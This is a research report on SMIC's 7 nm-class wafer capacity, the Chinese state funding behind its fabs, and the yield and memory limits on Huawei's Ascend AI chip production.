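Machines are the most useful thing to count, because the scarcest type limits the output of the whole fab. By the 2023 estimate given earlier, an N+2 wafer needs about 22 minutes in total on lithography machines, so one machine running without a break could expose about 1,960 wafers in a 30-day month. At that rate, 45,000 wafers a month would take 23 machines and 20,000 would take about ten. A real fab needs more, because machines stop for maintenance. If N+3 needs ten more exposures than N+2, the same 23 machines can handle only about 39,000 wafers a month. Moving to a finer process can therefore reduce SMIC's advanced capacity even if it keeps all its machines.

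Import records show roughly how many machines have entered China but not what they are used for. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that ASML's NXT:1980 can print both 7 nm-class and older chips, and that some SMIC sites have been allowed to buy it. It also reports that Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment when they expect new controls. Imports can therefore rise long before production does.

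Satellite images show when a fab was built and how large it is, but not which machines are inside. Ahmad and Wagner's teardown of the Kirin 9030 established that SMIC was making chips on N+3, but a teardown can't show how many wafers a fab produces. Most published capacity figures therefore also rely on interviews with equipment suppliers, engineers and officials, who are almost always anonymous.

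### The published estimates

In March 2025, SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of the year, according to industry sources cited by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and reported in Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. To get there, SMIC had bought American etching, deposition and inspection machines through other Chinese companies.

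The most detailed forecast came from SemiAnalysis in September 2025. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this forecast conservative and expected Huawei's own fabs, which it excludes, to add more capacity.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei published a much lower figure in February 2026. Its sources said China as a whole was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month of relatively advanced chips, meaning 7 nm and possibly 5 nm "performance levels", and aimed to reach 100,000 a month within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gave the same numbers. Some of Nikkei's sources also described a plan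 to add another 500,000 by 2030.

In a note to clients that month, the Swiss bank UBS also gave figures based on its own discussions with the industry. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes them as 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025, 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026, and a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware interprets these figures as covering all processes at 28 nm and finer.

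| Source and date | Wafers a month (12-inch) | What the figure covers | Basis | Share of SMIC's current total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025, in Zafar | 50,000 by end of 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm | Target, from industry sources | 10% |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 at end of 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | Estimated capacity | 9% |
| Same | 60,000 in 2026 | Same | Forecast | 12% |
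| Same | 80,000 in 2027 | Same | Forecast | 16% |
| Nikkei, February 2026, in TrendForce | Under 20,000 | All China, 7 nm-class and better | Current output, from unnamed sources | Under 4% |
| Same | 100,000 in one to two years | Same | Target | 20% |
| UBS, February 2026, in Tom's Hardware | 30,000–50,000 in 2025 | Several Chinese fabs, probably 28 nm and below | Industry discussions | 6–10% |

The last column compares every figure, including those for all of China, with SMIC's 496,000 wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026.

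### Why the figures are so far apart

The widest gap is between Nikkei's "fewer than 20,000" and the SemiAnalysis estimate of 45,000, made five months apart. The smaller number is for the whole country and the larger one is for a single company, which makes the gap harder to explain. Both figures start at 7 nm, so a difference in nodes doesn't explain it either.

Part of the gap may come from the difference between output and capacity. TrendForce describes Nikkei's figure as output, meaning wafers the fabs produced, whereas the SemiAnalysis figure is what the lines could handle. A fab can run well below capacity, particularly when the line is new. Output also lags capacity because a wafer started in October may not leave the fab until the new year. Epoch AI's model of Huawei's production includes five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished Ascend unit. If SMIC was still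 adding machines in late 2025, its February output reflected the smaller number it had in the autumn.

SMIC's utilisation rate suggests that idle time cannot explain the whole gap. SMIC ran at 95.7 per cent of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*. Its total capacity then was about 471,000 12-inch-equivalent wafers a month, so about 20,000 were idle. Even if all the idle capacity had been on the advanced lines, lines with a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month would still have processed about 25,000, which is more than Nikkei's sources gave for the whole country.

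That calculation assumes that SMIC's published capacity includes all the advanced lines SemiAnalysis counted, which may not be true. Zhao told investors in February 2026 that SMIC had bought some key machines early but had not yet been able to get the equipment that goes with them, so the machines "may not be able to form production lines this year". An analyst who counts lithography machines would include these unfinished lines, while SMIC would presumably leave them out of its capacity until they could process wafers. Zhao did not say which processes the machines were for. Tom's Hardware presumes they were for advanced processes, which is reasonable because advanced lines are the hardest to equip under the controls.

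A few missing machines on a production line are the best available explanation for how SMIC could have equipment for 45,000 wafers a month but produce far fewer. Such a gap would also make the CSIS target of 50,000 consistent with much lower output at the deadline. Alternatively, Nikkei's sources may have been wrong or may have counted only some of the fabs. On this evidence, 45,000 is probably the capacity of the equipment SMIC had installed by the end of 2025, and 20,000 is probably a low estimate of its output.

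The UBS figures for China's capacity at 28 nm and below may be yearly additions rather than totals. Tom's Hardware reads the 2025 figure of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers as total capacity and concludes that SMIC's 7 nm lines must be considerably smaller. But the quoted note refers to the "combined capacity expansion" of several fabs, and UBS's 2027 target of 150,000 to 160,000 fits yearly additions better. Adding 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025, 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026 and a similar amount in 2027 gives 130,000 to 170,000. If the figures were totals, China would have to add about 100,000 in 2027 alone. Yearly additions would set no upper limit on SMIC's 7 nm capacity.

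Any of these totals would be higher under the American legal threshold of 16 or 14 nm. SMIC's 14 nm and 7 nm-class processes use many of the same machines, so the company can move some equipment between them. The share of a line that counts as 7 nm capacity can therefore depend on which orders SMIC is filling that month.

### Is the advanced capacity full?

Demand for SMIC's advanced wafers appears strong. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called that capacity a more immediate constraint on China's effort to replace Nvidia than chip design ability. With so many customers waiting, SMIC would have little reason to leave a working advanced line idle.

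Huawei may be less short of wafers than the others. In 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, and that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit their production instead. Epoch AI still considered memory the main limit in 2026, but noted that SMIC's output could become the constraint if Huawei used more logic silicon per unit of memory. Both views are consistent with Liang and Li, who compared SMIC's capacity with design ability, not memory supply. Huawei also needs SMIC's wafers for phones. Patel and colleagues estimated that only a small part of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend dies in 2025, because small phone processors were less affected by defects and made better business sense.

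### How fast it could grow

SMIC's total capacity, across all nodes, gives a rough check on the forecasts. According to TrendForce, it was 1.059 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of 2025, about 111,000 more than a year earlier. That increase is equivalent to about 49,000 12-inch wafers a month. Zhao expected to add around 40,000 in 2026. By the end of September, SMIC had added nearly 26,000, including about 8,000 in the second quarter, a figure AnySilicon attributes to management.

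SemiAnalysis expected the advanced lines to grow by 15,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would account for more than a third of the 40,000 in new capacity. That is possible, but Zhao has mostly described demand for older types of chips, and Tom's Hardware notes that the new capacity need not be advanced. SMIC could also convert older lines, which would not raise the published total and could lower it, because each advanced wafer needs more machine time.

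The target that Nikkei reported is much harder to meet. Going from under 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month means adding more than 80,000, or at least two years of SMIC's entire expansion at the 2026 pace. But the plan also includes Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, and several fabs linked to Huawei, so SMIC would not have to add all of that capacity itself. If SMIC already has equipment for 45,000 wafers a month, much of the increase could come from completing and running partly built lines. How soon China reaches the target would then depend on getting the missing machines, which the export controls are meant to withhold.

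The further 500,000 wafers by 2030 would slightly exceed SMIC's current capacity across all nodes. SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment and materials suppliers, put world capacity at 7 nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and expected 1.4 million in 2028. China would be aiming for 600,000, more than 40 per cent of that 2028 total, without EUV machines. This target is better understood as an ambition than a forecast. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) treats even a smaller increase, in which foundries such as SMIC double their wafer capacity, as a scenario.

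### Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen

SMIC's best-known advanced site is SMIC South in Shanghai. McCaul described a wafer bridge between it and the neighbouring fab. If wafers can cross the bridge for some of their processing steps, the site can finish more advanced wafers than a count of the machines inside SMIC South would suggest.

SMIC has also been expanding its advanced production at fabs in Beijing and Shenzhen, according to SemiAnalysis research cited by Tom's Hardware. SMIC announced the Shenzhen fab in March 2021 as a $2.35 billion joint venture with the city government, to make 40,000 12-inch wafers a month at 28 nm and larger nodes, according to EnkiAI's *SMIC's AI Chip Strategy 2026*. An estimate based on announced plans would therefore count all of the fab's capacity as older chips and miss any advanced production there. If SMIC has since given part of the building to 7 nm-class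 work, the 40,000 figure would also overstate that part's output, because advanced wafers need many more processing steps.

### Hua Hong's 7 nm line

Until 2026 SMIC was the only Chinese company known to make 7 nm-class chips in volume. Hua Hong had specialised in older processes. Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei, reports that it then moved towards more advanced ones under pressure from central and local governments and with technical help from Huawei. In February 2026 Hua Hong was expanding production at 28 and 22 nm.

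The Hua Hong group can now also make 7 nm-class chips, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and summarised in heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The sources expected output of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Biren, a Chinese designer of AI processors, plans to use the line. heise suggests that AI processors suit a small, costly line better than phone processors do, because their buyers care less about price.

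Hua Hong appears to have obtained the process from SMIC, its larger rival. Ahmad and Wagner reported in June that SMIC was licensing N+2 and N+3 to HLMC, Hua Hong's chipmaking arm, on the government's orders. A licence would spare Hua Hong years of development, but its engineers would still have to get the process working on their own machines. Those probably include older ASML lithography machines, since heise reports that Chinese-made ones can only reach about 28 nm.

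How far Hua Hong's production has got is unclear. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. Both accounts could be accurate if Hua Hong was making trial wafers but not yet selling chips in volume. A few thousand wafers a month would add little to the national total in 2026, but estimates for SMIC alone will not include them, and a teardown may not easily show which foundry made a chip if both use the same process.

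## How the Chinese state pays for SMIC's fabs

SMIC spent about 60 billion yuan on plant and other long-term assets in 2025, equal to 89 per cent of its revenue, according to its annual report, *2025 年年度报告* (2026). Its operations generated 20 billion yuan in cash, a third of what it spent. SMIC's spending exceeds its operating cash flow every year, and from 2022 to 2025 the shortfall totalled nearly $15 billion. Borrowing covered almost half of that, and outside investors in SMIC's subsidiaries put in roughly $4 billion. The most important of these investors are funds whose money comes mainly from the central government, state-owned companies and the cities where the fabs are located.

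### The Big Fund, Shanghai and Datang

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, buys stakes in chip companies. It has three phases, each a separate company with its own investors. The Ministry of Finance is the largest shareholder in all three, followed by the investment arm of the China Development Bank, a state lender. China's tobacco monopoly was a large investor in the first two phases, and the biggest state-owned banks joined the third.

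| Phase | Founded | Registered capital | Finance ministry's share | Money committed to SMIC South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | September 2014 | 99 billion yuan | 36.5% | $0.95 billion |
| II | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan | 11.0% | $1.50 billion |
| III | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | 17.4% | $1.83 billion |

Investors buy shares in the Big Fund, which then buys a stake in SMIC South, SMIC's advanced-chip subsidiary. If the investors in Big Fund III share its $1.83 billion investment in proportion to their holdings, about $320 million comes from the finance ministry and $565 million from five state banks. TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) described six state banks as investing directly in SMIC South, but SMIC's December 2025 filing lists banks only as investors in Big Fund III, not as shareholders in the subsidiary.

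Shanghai, where SMIC South is based, set up its own chip funds in 2016 and 2020. A venture capital company owned by the city is the main investor in both. Two more Shanghai investors joined SMIC South in the latest round. The city's state-assets regulator owns all of one, Taixin Dingji, and city and district bodies own nearly all of the other. Big Fund I owns about a tenth of the first Shanghai fund, so adding up the announced sizes of all these funds would count some money twice.

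The state also owns shares in the parent company. The largest identified shareholder is China Information and Communication Technology Group, a state-owned telecommunications equipment maker, which holds 13.50 per cent, mostly through its subsidiary Datang. Big Fund I has 6.80 per cent and Big Fund II 1.49 per cent, according to SMIC's filing of June 2026. These holders and four Beijing investors together own about 24 per cent. SMIC reports that it has no controlling shareholder.

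### The joint venture at SMIC South

SMIC set up its subsidiary SMIC South in December 2016 and has since raised most of the subsidiary's capital from state funds. In 2018 it brought in Big Fund I and the first Shanghai fund, which together put up just under half of SMIC South's $3.5 billion in capital. In May 2020 the partners agreed to add $3 billion, of which SMIC would pay a quarter. Caixin (2020) reported that Big Fund II would contribute $1.5 billion and the second Shanghai fund $750 million.

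SMIC's *Discloseable and Connected Transaction in Relation to Proposed Capital Contribution* (2020) shows that these payments bought 23.077 and 11.538 per cent of SMIC South, the advanced subsidiary. SMIC's own stake in SMIC South fell from 50.1 to 38.5 per cent. Some accounts of the 2020 deal mistakenly describe the purchases as stakes in SMIC itself, which makes the state's hold on SMIC look much larger than it was and hides how much of the subsidiary was owned by other investors. Big Fund I separately held 14.42 per cent of the parent company at the time.

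SMIC told its shareholders that the partnership would speed up advanced production and "relieve the Company from spending large amount of cash". At the time, SMIC South could process 6,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and was aiming for 35,000 at 14 nm and below. The partners budgeted $9.06 billion in total and expected to borrow the $2.56 billion not covered by their capital from banks and shareholders.

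They agreed on a much larger round on 29 December 2025, worth $7.78 billion. The investors were to pay 40 per cent by the end of that month and the rest by the end of 2026.

| Investors in SMIC South | Paid in by 2020 round | 2025 round | Stake before | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | $2.50 billion | $3.66 billion | 38.5% | 41.6% |
| Big Fund, all phases | $2.45 billion | $1.83 billion | 37.6% | 32.6% |
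| Shanghai investors | $1.55 billion | $2.28 billion | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| Total | $6.50 billion | $7.78 billion | 100% | 100% |

State funds will have supplied 57 per cent of SMIC South's $14.3 billion in shareholder capital once all the shareholders have paid their contributions. SMIC still runs the fab and nominates four of SMIC South's seven directors. This counts as control under accounting rules, so SMIC consolidates the subsidiary. It reports all of SMIC South's revenue, costs and assets as its own, then deducts the outside investors' share of the profit at the bottom of the income statement.

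Investors in the 2025 round, including the funds and SMIC, paid about $2.17 for each dollar of registered capital, compared with one dollar in 2020. That price valued SMIC South's existing business at about $14 billion, roughly 1.7 times its net assets. The premium could reflect confidence in SMIC South's future profits or a willingness to overpay for a national priority. SMIC's only stated reason for the round was to reduce the subsidiary's debt relative to its assets. TrendForce expected SMIC South to spend the money mainly on new technology and capacity.

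### How joint ventures change SMIC's accounts

A fab buys its machines up front but records the cost over several years, as depreciation. The annual charge stays the same whether or not the machines are running or the dies they produce work. In the third quarter of 2026 SMIC had revenue of $3.19 billion and a cost of sales of $2.24 billion. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) calculated that depreciation and amortisation made up $946 million of that cost, or about 42 per cent.

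SMIC made a profit of $651 million in the quarter. About a third of it, $223 million, went to the outside shareholders of its subsidiaries, leaving $428 million for SMIC's own shareholders. The joint ventures cost SMIC's shareholders a large part of the profit in a good quarter, but they also reduced the capital those shareholders had to put up.

The outside shareholders also bear part of a new fab's losses. SMIC South lost $94 million in 2019 on revenue of $9 million, and SMIC's partners bore about half of the loss. The 2024 accounts suggest that outside investors were also bearing losses at other fabs. SMIC South earned 3.93 billion yuan that year, and SMIC North, the Beijing subsidiary, earned 1.68 billion. The outside investors' share of those two profits was about 3.2 billion yuan, but their share of profit across the whole group was only 1.7 billion. Unless internal accounting adjustments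 explain the difference, they absorbed about 1.6 billion yuan of losses at SMIC's other subsidiaries, equal to more than 40 per cent of the 3.70 billion yuan profit that SMIC reported for its own shareholders.

SMIC has spent a far larger share of its revenue on capital investment than TSMC has. In 2024 TSMC's capital spending was about $30 billion, a third of its $90 billion revenue, and its operations generated more than enough cash to pay for it. SMIC's capital spending was about 94 per cent of its revenue that year and 89 per cent in 2025. It fell to 61 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 34 per cent in the third, when SMIC spent $1.09 billion.

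The third-quarter ratio matches TSMC's, but it may understate what SMIC is investing. SMIC also put $1.31 billion into associates, companies in which it has a large stake but not control, and did not disclose which ones. Some of its associates are investment funds. If others are building fabs, their spending will not appear in SMIC's capital expenditure. Equipment deliveries also vary widely from quarter to quarter.

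### Buying out the Beijing investors

SMIC North shows how state investors can get their money back. SMIC owned 51 per cent of this subsidiary, and Big Fund I and four Beijing investors owned the rest. SMIC agreed to buy their 49 per cent for 40.6 billion yuan ($5.8 billion), according to Caixin's *SMIC Buys Out Chip Unit For $5.8 Billion in Consolidation Push* (2025). Yicai's *SMIC Gets First Regulatory Nod for Largest M&A in China's Wafer Foundry* (2026) called it the largest merger or acquisition in the Chinese foundry industry. SMIC completed the purchase in June 2026, paying entirely with 547 million new shares. It issued them at 74.20 yuan each, 20 per cent below the average price of its shares over the previous 120 trading days.

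The timing suited SMIC because, according to TrendForce, many of SMIC North's most expensive machines no longer added to its reported costs by 2024 and 2025. SMIC North makes chips at 28 to 65 nm on lines that opened from 2013 onwards, and foundries usually depreciate their machines over five to seven years. SMIC North's profit rose from 585 million yuan in 2023 to 1.68 billion in 2024. SMIC's shareholders now receive all of that profit instead of about half, which helps to offset the depreciation on newer fabs.

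They paid a high price for the 49 per cent stake. Its share of 2024 profits was about 820 million yuan, or 2 per cent of the purchase price. If the company's total profits reach the 3 to 4 billion yuan a year that TrendForce expects, the return would be 3.6 to 4.8 per cent.

The sellers exchanged a stake in an unlisted factory for shares they can sell on the stock market after 12 months. At the closing price on 12 November 2026, those shares were worth about 61 billion yuan, about 50% more than the agreed price. Big Fund I's term ends in September 2029, so it has reason to want assets that are easy to sell. It has already been reducing its older holding in SMIC. Its Hong Kong subsidiary owned 797 million shares in June 2020 and 383 million in December 2025, according to a notice the fund issued under its Chinese name, 国家集成电路基金 (2025). By late June 2026, the subsidiary held 225 million.

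The Big Fund pays for a fab when the risk is highest and accepts low returns or losses while the machines depreciate. Unlike a grant programme, it can later recover its money through the stock market and use it elsewhere. If SMIC bought out the investors in SMIC South in the same way, its private shareholders would bear much of the cost through dilution.

### Grants and tax relief

The direct subsidies that SMIC discloses are small compared with its investment. Its annual report lists 1.58 billion yuan of government grants among its one-off items for 2025, equal to about a fifth of the group's net profit. This is a minimum because it excludes continuing grants that SMIC receives under fixed state rules. One-off grants were much lower in the first half of 2026, at $20 million against a profit of $964 million, according to SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026).

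SMIC also pays little tax. It recorded 577 million yuan of income tax in 2025 on a pre-tax profit of 7.79 billion, a rate of 7.4 per cent, compared with China's standard rate of 25 per cent. At the standard rate it would have owed about 1.4 billion yuan more. Not all of that difference is tax relief, because companies do not normally pay tax again on their share of an associate's profit.

The tax relief is easier to see at SMIC South, where profit was the same before and after tax in both 2023 and 2024. A 2020 State Council policy would explain this, because it exempts qualifying fabs at 28 nm or finer from corporate income tax for ten years. On SMIC South's 2024 profit, the exemption would have been worth about 980 million yuan.

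The one-off grants and lower tax bill together came to about 3 billion yuan in 2025, only 5 per cent of what SMIC spent on plant. State equity matters more. SMIC does not have to repay it or pay interest on it, and the funds have accepted returns that private investors might refuse.

### Would a private company run these lines?

Critics of Chinese industrial policy often argue that state money lets SMIC run production lines with yields too low for any private company to accept. Low yields do raise the cost of each working die. If a finished wafer costs $6,000 and carries 80 dies, each working die costs $250 at a yield of 30 per cent and $125 at 60 per cent. SMIC's yields are not public, but there is fairly good evidence against the lowest estimates.

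SMIC South's profits are evidence against the strong version of this claim. It made a profit of 3.93 billion yuan in 2024, equal to 73 per cent of the group's net profit before the outside investors took their share. Subsidies do not account for all of this profit. Even if SMIC South received all of the group's 1.33 billion yuan in one-off grants that year, subtracting them and then 25 per cent tax on the rest leaves about 2 billion yuan.

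SMIC South makes both 14 nm and 7 nm-class chips, and SMIC does not publish the subsidiary's revenue by process, so a profit for the whole subsidiary could hide a loss on its newest process. SMIC's prices may also be unusually high, because Huawei cannot use TSMC and SMIC can therefore charge it more than a foundry with competitors could. If so, the US export controls make SMIC's low-yield lines more profitable. It is also unclear whether Huawei pays for whole wafers or only for working dies, and therefore which company bears the cost of poor yield.

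Private companies also run low-yield lines, as Samsung did with its 4 nm process. Once a foundry has bought its machines, it is better off running them as long as customers pay more than the cost of materials, labour and power. A foundry may also accept early losses because yield usually improves with practice.

The claim is stronger for building new lines. After the adjustments for grants and tax, SMIC South's profit would be 3 to 4 per cent of its net assets. SMIC as a whole earned 2.5 per cent on its shareholders' equity in 2024 and 3.4 per cent in 2025, about what it paid in interest on its debt. It proposed no dividend for 2025. Few private investors would fund an expansion on this scale for such returns alone, particularly when new export controls could cut off the fab's supply of equipment or spare parts.

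SMIC has also raised some private money. Its Shanghai share listing in July 2020 raised about 46 billion yuan, some of which it had planned to spend on SMIC South. On 12 November 2026 the shares cost 111.72 yuan each, about 177 times SMIC's earnings per share for 2025. Investors who buy at that price must expect much higher profits, continued state support, or both. US Treasury restrictions prevent Americans from buying the shares.

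State money has probably affected how much advanced capacity SMIC builds, and how early, more than whether it keeps a finished line running. Without that money, SMIC could still have made 7 nm-class chips for Huawei, but it would have had to borrow more, charge more or expand more slowly.

### Three replies from SMIC's defenders

Other governments pay for fabs too. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories, and the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in 2025. Germany agreed to give up to €5 billion towards a Dresden fab that is majority-owned by TSMC and will cost more than €10 billion. That is a larger proportion of the total cost than SMIC's 2020 plan required from state funds, and Germany gets no equity in return. SMIC's funding is unusual because state-backed investors own nearly all of SMIC South that SMIC does not, and have put in more money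 in every funding round. TSMC's partners in Dresden, by contrast, are three private chip companies that plan to use the fab.

Defenders can also point to SMIC's rising profits. Profit for its shareholders in the first nine months of 2026 was 7.31 billion yuan under Chinese accounting rules, up 92 per cent on a year earlier (文, 2026, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*). One-off items, mostly gains at associates, supplied $243 million of the $677 million that SMIC earned for its shareholders in the first half. But operating profit in the third quarter, which did not depend on those gains, was $710 million, double that of a year earlier. If profits stay at this level, SMIC will need less state capital for each new line.

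The third reply is that a state shareholding does not prove that officials decide what SMIC makes. Under the 2020 agreement, SMIC South's directors must agree unanimously before the company changes its capital, admits new investors or amends its articles. The state funds' directors can therefore block an expansion, but the published terms do not let them choose customers or products. SMIC's management gives commercial reasons for its choices. Ma reported that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said in November that SMIC had shifted capacity because demand from Chinese customers was growing faster than demand overall.

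Huang Dengshan, a vice-president of all three phases of the Big Fund, sits on SMIC's board, though he abstained from the vote on the 2025 funding round. In his letter to shareholders for 2025, SMIC's chairman listed "服务大局", a common official phrase for serving the wider national interest, among the aims for 2026. Neither fact shows that the government directed a particular order, and Datang's stake does not show that SMIC makes chips for the military. The most specific evidence of state direction is the government order, reported by Ahmad and Wagner, that SMIC license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong. A company free to follow its own commercial interest would have had little reason to do this.

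## From SMIC wafers to Huawei AI chips

A 12-inch SMIC wafer probably yields only about ten Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025. SMIC could still make millions a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Huawei produces far fewer, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SMIC does not make. SMIC's wafer capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many AI chips Huawei can sell.

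### Dies, defects and chips per wafer

A short formula gives the approximate number of whole dies on a round wafer:

dies per wafer = (wafer area / die area) − (wafer circumference / die diagonal)

The number of square dies of area S that fit on a wafer of diameter d is roughly πd²/4S − πd/√(2S). The first term is the number that would fit if no silicon were wasted. The second, the edge term, subtracts the dies cut off by the wafer's edge. A 12-inch wafer is 300 mm across, so its area is about 70,700 square millimetres and its circumference 942 mm.

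The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400, according to Epoch AI. The formula gives about 80 dies per wafer for the 910C (106.3 − 25.8) and about 143 for the 950 (176.7 − 33.3).

A second formula estimates how many of those dies work:

yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

The Poisson yield model assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die. SMIC publishes no defect figures, so the density used here, 0.2 defects per square centimetre, is an assumption. At that density, a 910C die of 6.65 square centimetres has 1.33 defects on average, and the yield, or share of dies with no defects, is exp(−1.33), or 26 per cent. For the 950, it is exp(−0.8), or 45 per cent.

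| Per 12-inch wafer, at 0.2 defects per cm² | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 26% | 45% |
| Working dies | 21 | 64 |
| Chips, at two dies each | 10.6 | 32 |
| Chips left if 75% survive packaging | 8 | 24 |

About 1.8 times as many 950 dies as 910C dies fit on a wafer, and each is 1.7 times as likely to work, so a wafer produces about three times as many chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield, because TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies and Huawei expected to depend much more on SMIC for the 950.

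Computing power per wafer rises less than the number of chips, because each 950 is less powerful than a 910C. On paper, a 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that first shipped in 2022, while a 910C has about 80 per cent. A wafer of 950s has about 1.9 times the computing power of a wafer of 910Cs. This comparison also assumes the same defect density for both chips, although SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, a harder process than the N+2 it uses for the 910C. If N+2 has 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a wafer still yields more 950s than 910Cs as long as N+3 has fewer than about 0.48, and the 950s have more total computing power as long as N+3 has fewer than about 0.36.

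These formulas work better for comparing two chips than for predicting an exact yield. Real defects tend to cluster, so more large dies are free of defects than the second formula predicts. The calculation also leaves out the smaller input-output dies that appear to sit beside the 950's logic dies.

### How many Ascends SMIC could make

The same arithmetic reproduces a well-known calculation in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. CSIS counted how many rectangles of the 910C's die size fit inside a wafer and also got about 80. It combined this with SMIC's target of 50,000 wafers a month and a yield of 20 per cent, which it had from an industry source:

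50,000 wafers × 80 dies × 20% / 2 dies per chip = 400,000 910Cs a month

That would be 4.8 million a year. CSIS offered it as a hypothetical and thought SMIC was unlikely to use all its 7 nm capacity for Ascends.

The yield is the least reliable number in the calculation. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield had doubled in a year to nearly 40 per cent and that Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent. Industry sources told CSIS that the report was wrong and the yield was still 20 per cent. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have included dies that work but perform below specification. In May the investment bank Mizuho estimated the 910C's yield at about 30 per cent, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

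The yield formula converts each claimed yield into a defect density. A 20 per cent yield on a 910C die implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and 40 per cent implies about 0.14, which is the density that Patel, Ahmad and Xie had heard for N+2 in 2023. A phone processor of 137 square millimetres would have a yield of about 72 per cent at the higher density and 83 per cent at the lower one. CSIS put SMIC's yield on phone processors at 50 to 70 per cent, which is closer to the 72 per cent implied by its own Ascend figure than to the 83 per cent implied by the newspaper's. But CSIS gathered both its phone and Ascend yields itself, so the match shows only that they are consistent with each other.

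Low yields on large dies are normal even at the best foundries. When Nvidia moved its AI chips to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, about 41.5 per cent of the dies were free of defects, according to CSIS. Apple's much smaller phone processor yielded over 90 per cent at roughly the same defect rate.

### Testing, packaging and other customers

Before packaging, the manufacturer tests the dies to separate fully working ones from those that are slow, partly broken or dead. Nvidia sells many of its imperfect dies in cheaper products. CSIS found little demand for Huawei's imperfect dies, so a flaw that would only lower an Nvidia chip's price can make an Ascend die unsaleable. SMIC was also short of American inspection and measurement tools, which made it harder to find the causes of defects and raise the yield.

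Packaging joins the logic dies and memory on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries data between them through thousands of tiny connections. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that roughly 75 per cent of 910Cs survived this step, which would cut the hypothetical 400,000 a month to 300,000. A failed package can also waste working dies and scarce memory. The risk will grow because Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two Ascend generations, and Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

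Ascend chips also compete for wafers with Huawei's processors for phones, laptops, data centres and telecommunications equipment, and with chips from other Chinese designers. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a wafer can yield about 350 phone processors of 137 square millimetres each, or ten Ascend 910Cs.

Huawei is well placed to compete for SMIC's capacity. CSIS heard that Huawei had more influence over SMIC than any other customer. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Huawei could make fewer phone chips, since Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still buy theirs from TSMC.

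### Why memory is the tighter limit

Each 910C needs 128 gigabytes of HBM, usually in eight stacks. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC alone would make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, an older Ascend chip that uses one of these dies. They expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends of all kinds, because it lacked HBM for the rest.

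Most of that memory was foreign. Months after the press first reported the plan, BIS announced restrictions on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those two dates. In total, China bought about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this stockpile in 2026.

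CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, is the main hope for replacing it. It has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. At the end of October 2026 it planned to start regular production within two months, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with around 70 per cent at South Korea's SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report summarised in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). As of 25 November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was selling chips with what it calls its own HBM, but had not named the manufacturer.

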